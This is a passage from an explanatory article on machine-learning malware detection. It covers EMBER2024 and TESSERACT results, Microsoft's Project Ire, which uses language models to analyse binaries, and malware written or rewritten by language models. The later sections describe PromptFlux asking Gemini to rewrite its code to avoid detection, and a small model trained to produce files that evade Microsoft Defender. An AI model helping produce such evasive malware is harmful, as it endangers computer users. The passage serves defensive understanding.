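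| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.899 |
| Undetected by every product at first | about 6,300 | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

The drop from 0.997 to 0.572 overstates the difficulty of the challenge set, because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge set. AUC does not depend on the share of malware, and its error (1 − AUC) still rose about fifteenfold. The classifier did much better on the new families than on the evasive files, even though the new families made up a smaller share of their test set.

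Evasion was therefore a bigger problem than unfamiliarity here. The evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the year that supplied the training data, so their age does not explain the result. The researchers selected these files because many products had missed them, so any classifier that relies on similar evidence was bound to have some difficulty with them.

The files in the challenge set also evaded about 70 products at first, including some from companies with enormous resources. The products caught up later, after the vendors had updated their signatures and models. Joyce and colleagues had the files scanned again at least 30 days after the first submission, and counted a file as malicious only if five or more unrelated products then detected it. A file that no product ever detected would count as harmless in this dataset, so even the low scores leave out the most successful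 malware.

Classifiers also become less accurate as malware changes. Many studies had hidden this decay by dividing their files at random, so that classifiers trained on some files newer than those in the test. TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, retested three published classifiers on 129,000 Android apps spanning three years. The researchers always trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, and kept malware as rare in the test as it is in practice. The retest showed that the F1 scores of up to 0.99 reported in earlier studies were inflated. The researchers also examined remedies such as active learning, in which experts label a few of the new files whose classifications are least certain.

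EMBER2024's ordinary test found little decay in performance, but it covered only the 12 weeks after training. Joyce and colleagues infer that their classifier handles new versions of known families well and loses accuracy mainly on entirely new families. Fresh labels help with both. More parameters would help only if the training data already contained the evidence needed to recognise the new files and a model of 32,000 scores had failed to learn it. None of these tests rules that out, because none compares small and large models on the new or evasive files.

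### Spending more compute on each file

Microsoft has tested an approach that uses much more computation. Project Ire, a prototype from August 2025, uses language models to reverse-engineer a program, as a human analyst would. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that the system first identifies the file's type and structure. It then reconstructs the order in which the program's parts can run, and uses decompilers (tools that turn machine code back into readable code) to examine the functions one by one. It records the evidence for each finding, and a separate tool checks the final report against that record.

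Microsoft tested the system on two sets of files. The first contained Windows drivers, some harmless and some that attackers are known to have used. The second contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for a human expert. All the files in the second set were newer than the language models' training data.

| Test | Malware caught | Share of alarms that were right | Harmless files flagged |
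|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 83% | 98% | 2% |
| Hard files | 26% | 89% | 4% |

These figures imply that about 55% of the hard files were malicious. The system would have caught about 570 of the roughly 2,200 malicious files. Lower-compute tools had failed to classify any of those 570, so the extra compute did help. But the system would have missed more than 1,600 others, even though it probably used thousands of times as much compute per file as a set of decision trees.

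The high share of correct alarms also depends on how common malware was among the files tested. If only 1% of files were malicious, about 6% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates. Checking every file this way would be unreliable and take a lot of compute. It makes more sense to let classifiers that need less compute handle most files and give the system the rest, as Microsoft did in the second test.

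The drivers may have been easier for reasons other than size. The malicious ones came from a public list, and descriptions of some could have been in the language models' training data, whereas the hard files were too new for that. The other tools had also already failed on the hard files. Microsoft does not report results for the same system with smaller or larger language models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of parameter count from that of the system's decompilers and other tools.

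In one case, the system wrote a report on malware from an advanced hacking group, and the report was strong enough to justify blocking the file automatically. Microsoft says that no other reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, had written such a report on that file. The later project page, *Project Ire*, repeats the 2025 driver results and says that the system will become part of Microsoft's Defender security software under the name Binary Analyzer.

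### Malware that language models write or rewrite

Malware that changes its appearance is much older than language models. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a filter that recognised only exact copies of yesterday's files would miss most of them. Language models add the ability to rewrite the program itself rather than only its packaging.

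In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described PromptFlux, a program that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to avoid detection. It appeared to still be in development, and the researchers found no sign that it could yet compromise a victim's computer. Because the program depended on an outside service, the company running the model could refuse its requests or close the account, and defenders could look for its connection to the service.

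In 2025, Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank trained an open model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an attacker's own computer, to produce files that evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product for businesses. About 8% of its attempts succeeded, compared with less than 1% for general-purpose models not trained for the task. Microsoft does not publish the size of the models in Defender, but it has far more data and compute than a single researcher.

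This is one of the closest real cases to a small generator facing a much better-equipped detector. The defender had a real advantage, since most attempts failed. But at an 8% success rate, an attacker who can test files privately needs 12 or 13 attempts on average for one to evade the detector, and the generator can produce that many easily.

Rewritten malware, unlike an AI-written essay, has to run and still do what the attacker wants. Some rewrites will break the program, which lowers the attacker's success rate whether or not the detector catches them. Cohen's proof rules out a perfect detector, but a security product can still stop a file that passes the first check once the file starts encrypting documents or contacting its operator.

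Detection at that stage may come too late for the first victim, because deleting the program does not recover stolen passwords. It does give the vendor a labelled example, which can protect other customers within hours if the attacker reuses the file. If the attacker generates a new file for every victim, the vendor has to rely on features the files share, such as their behaviour or the servers they contact.
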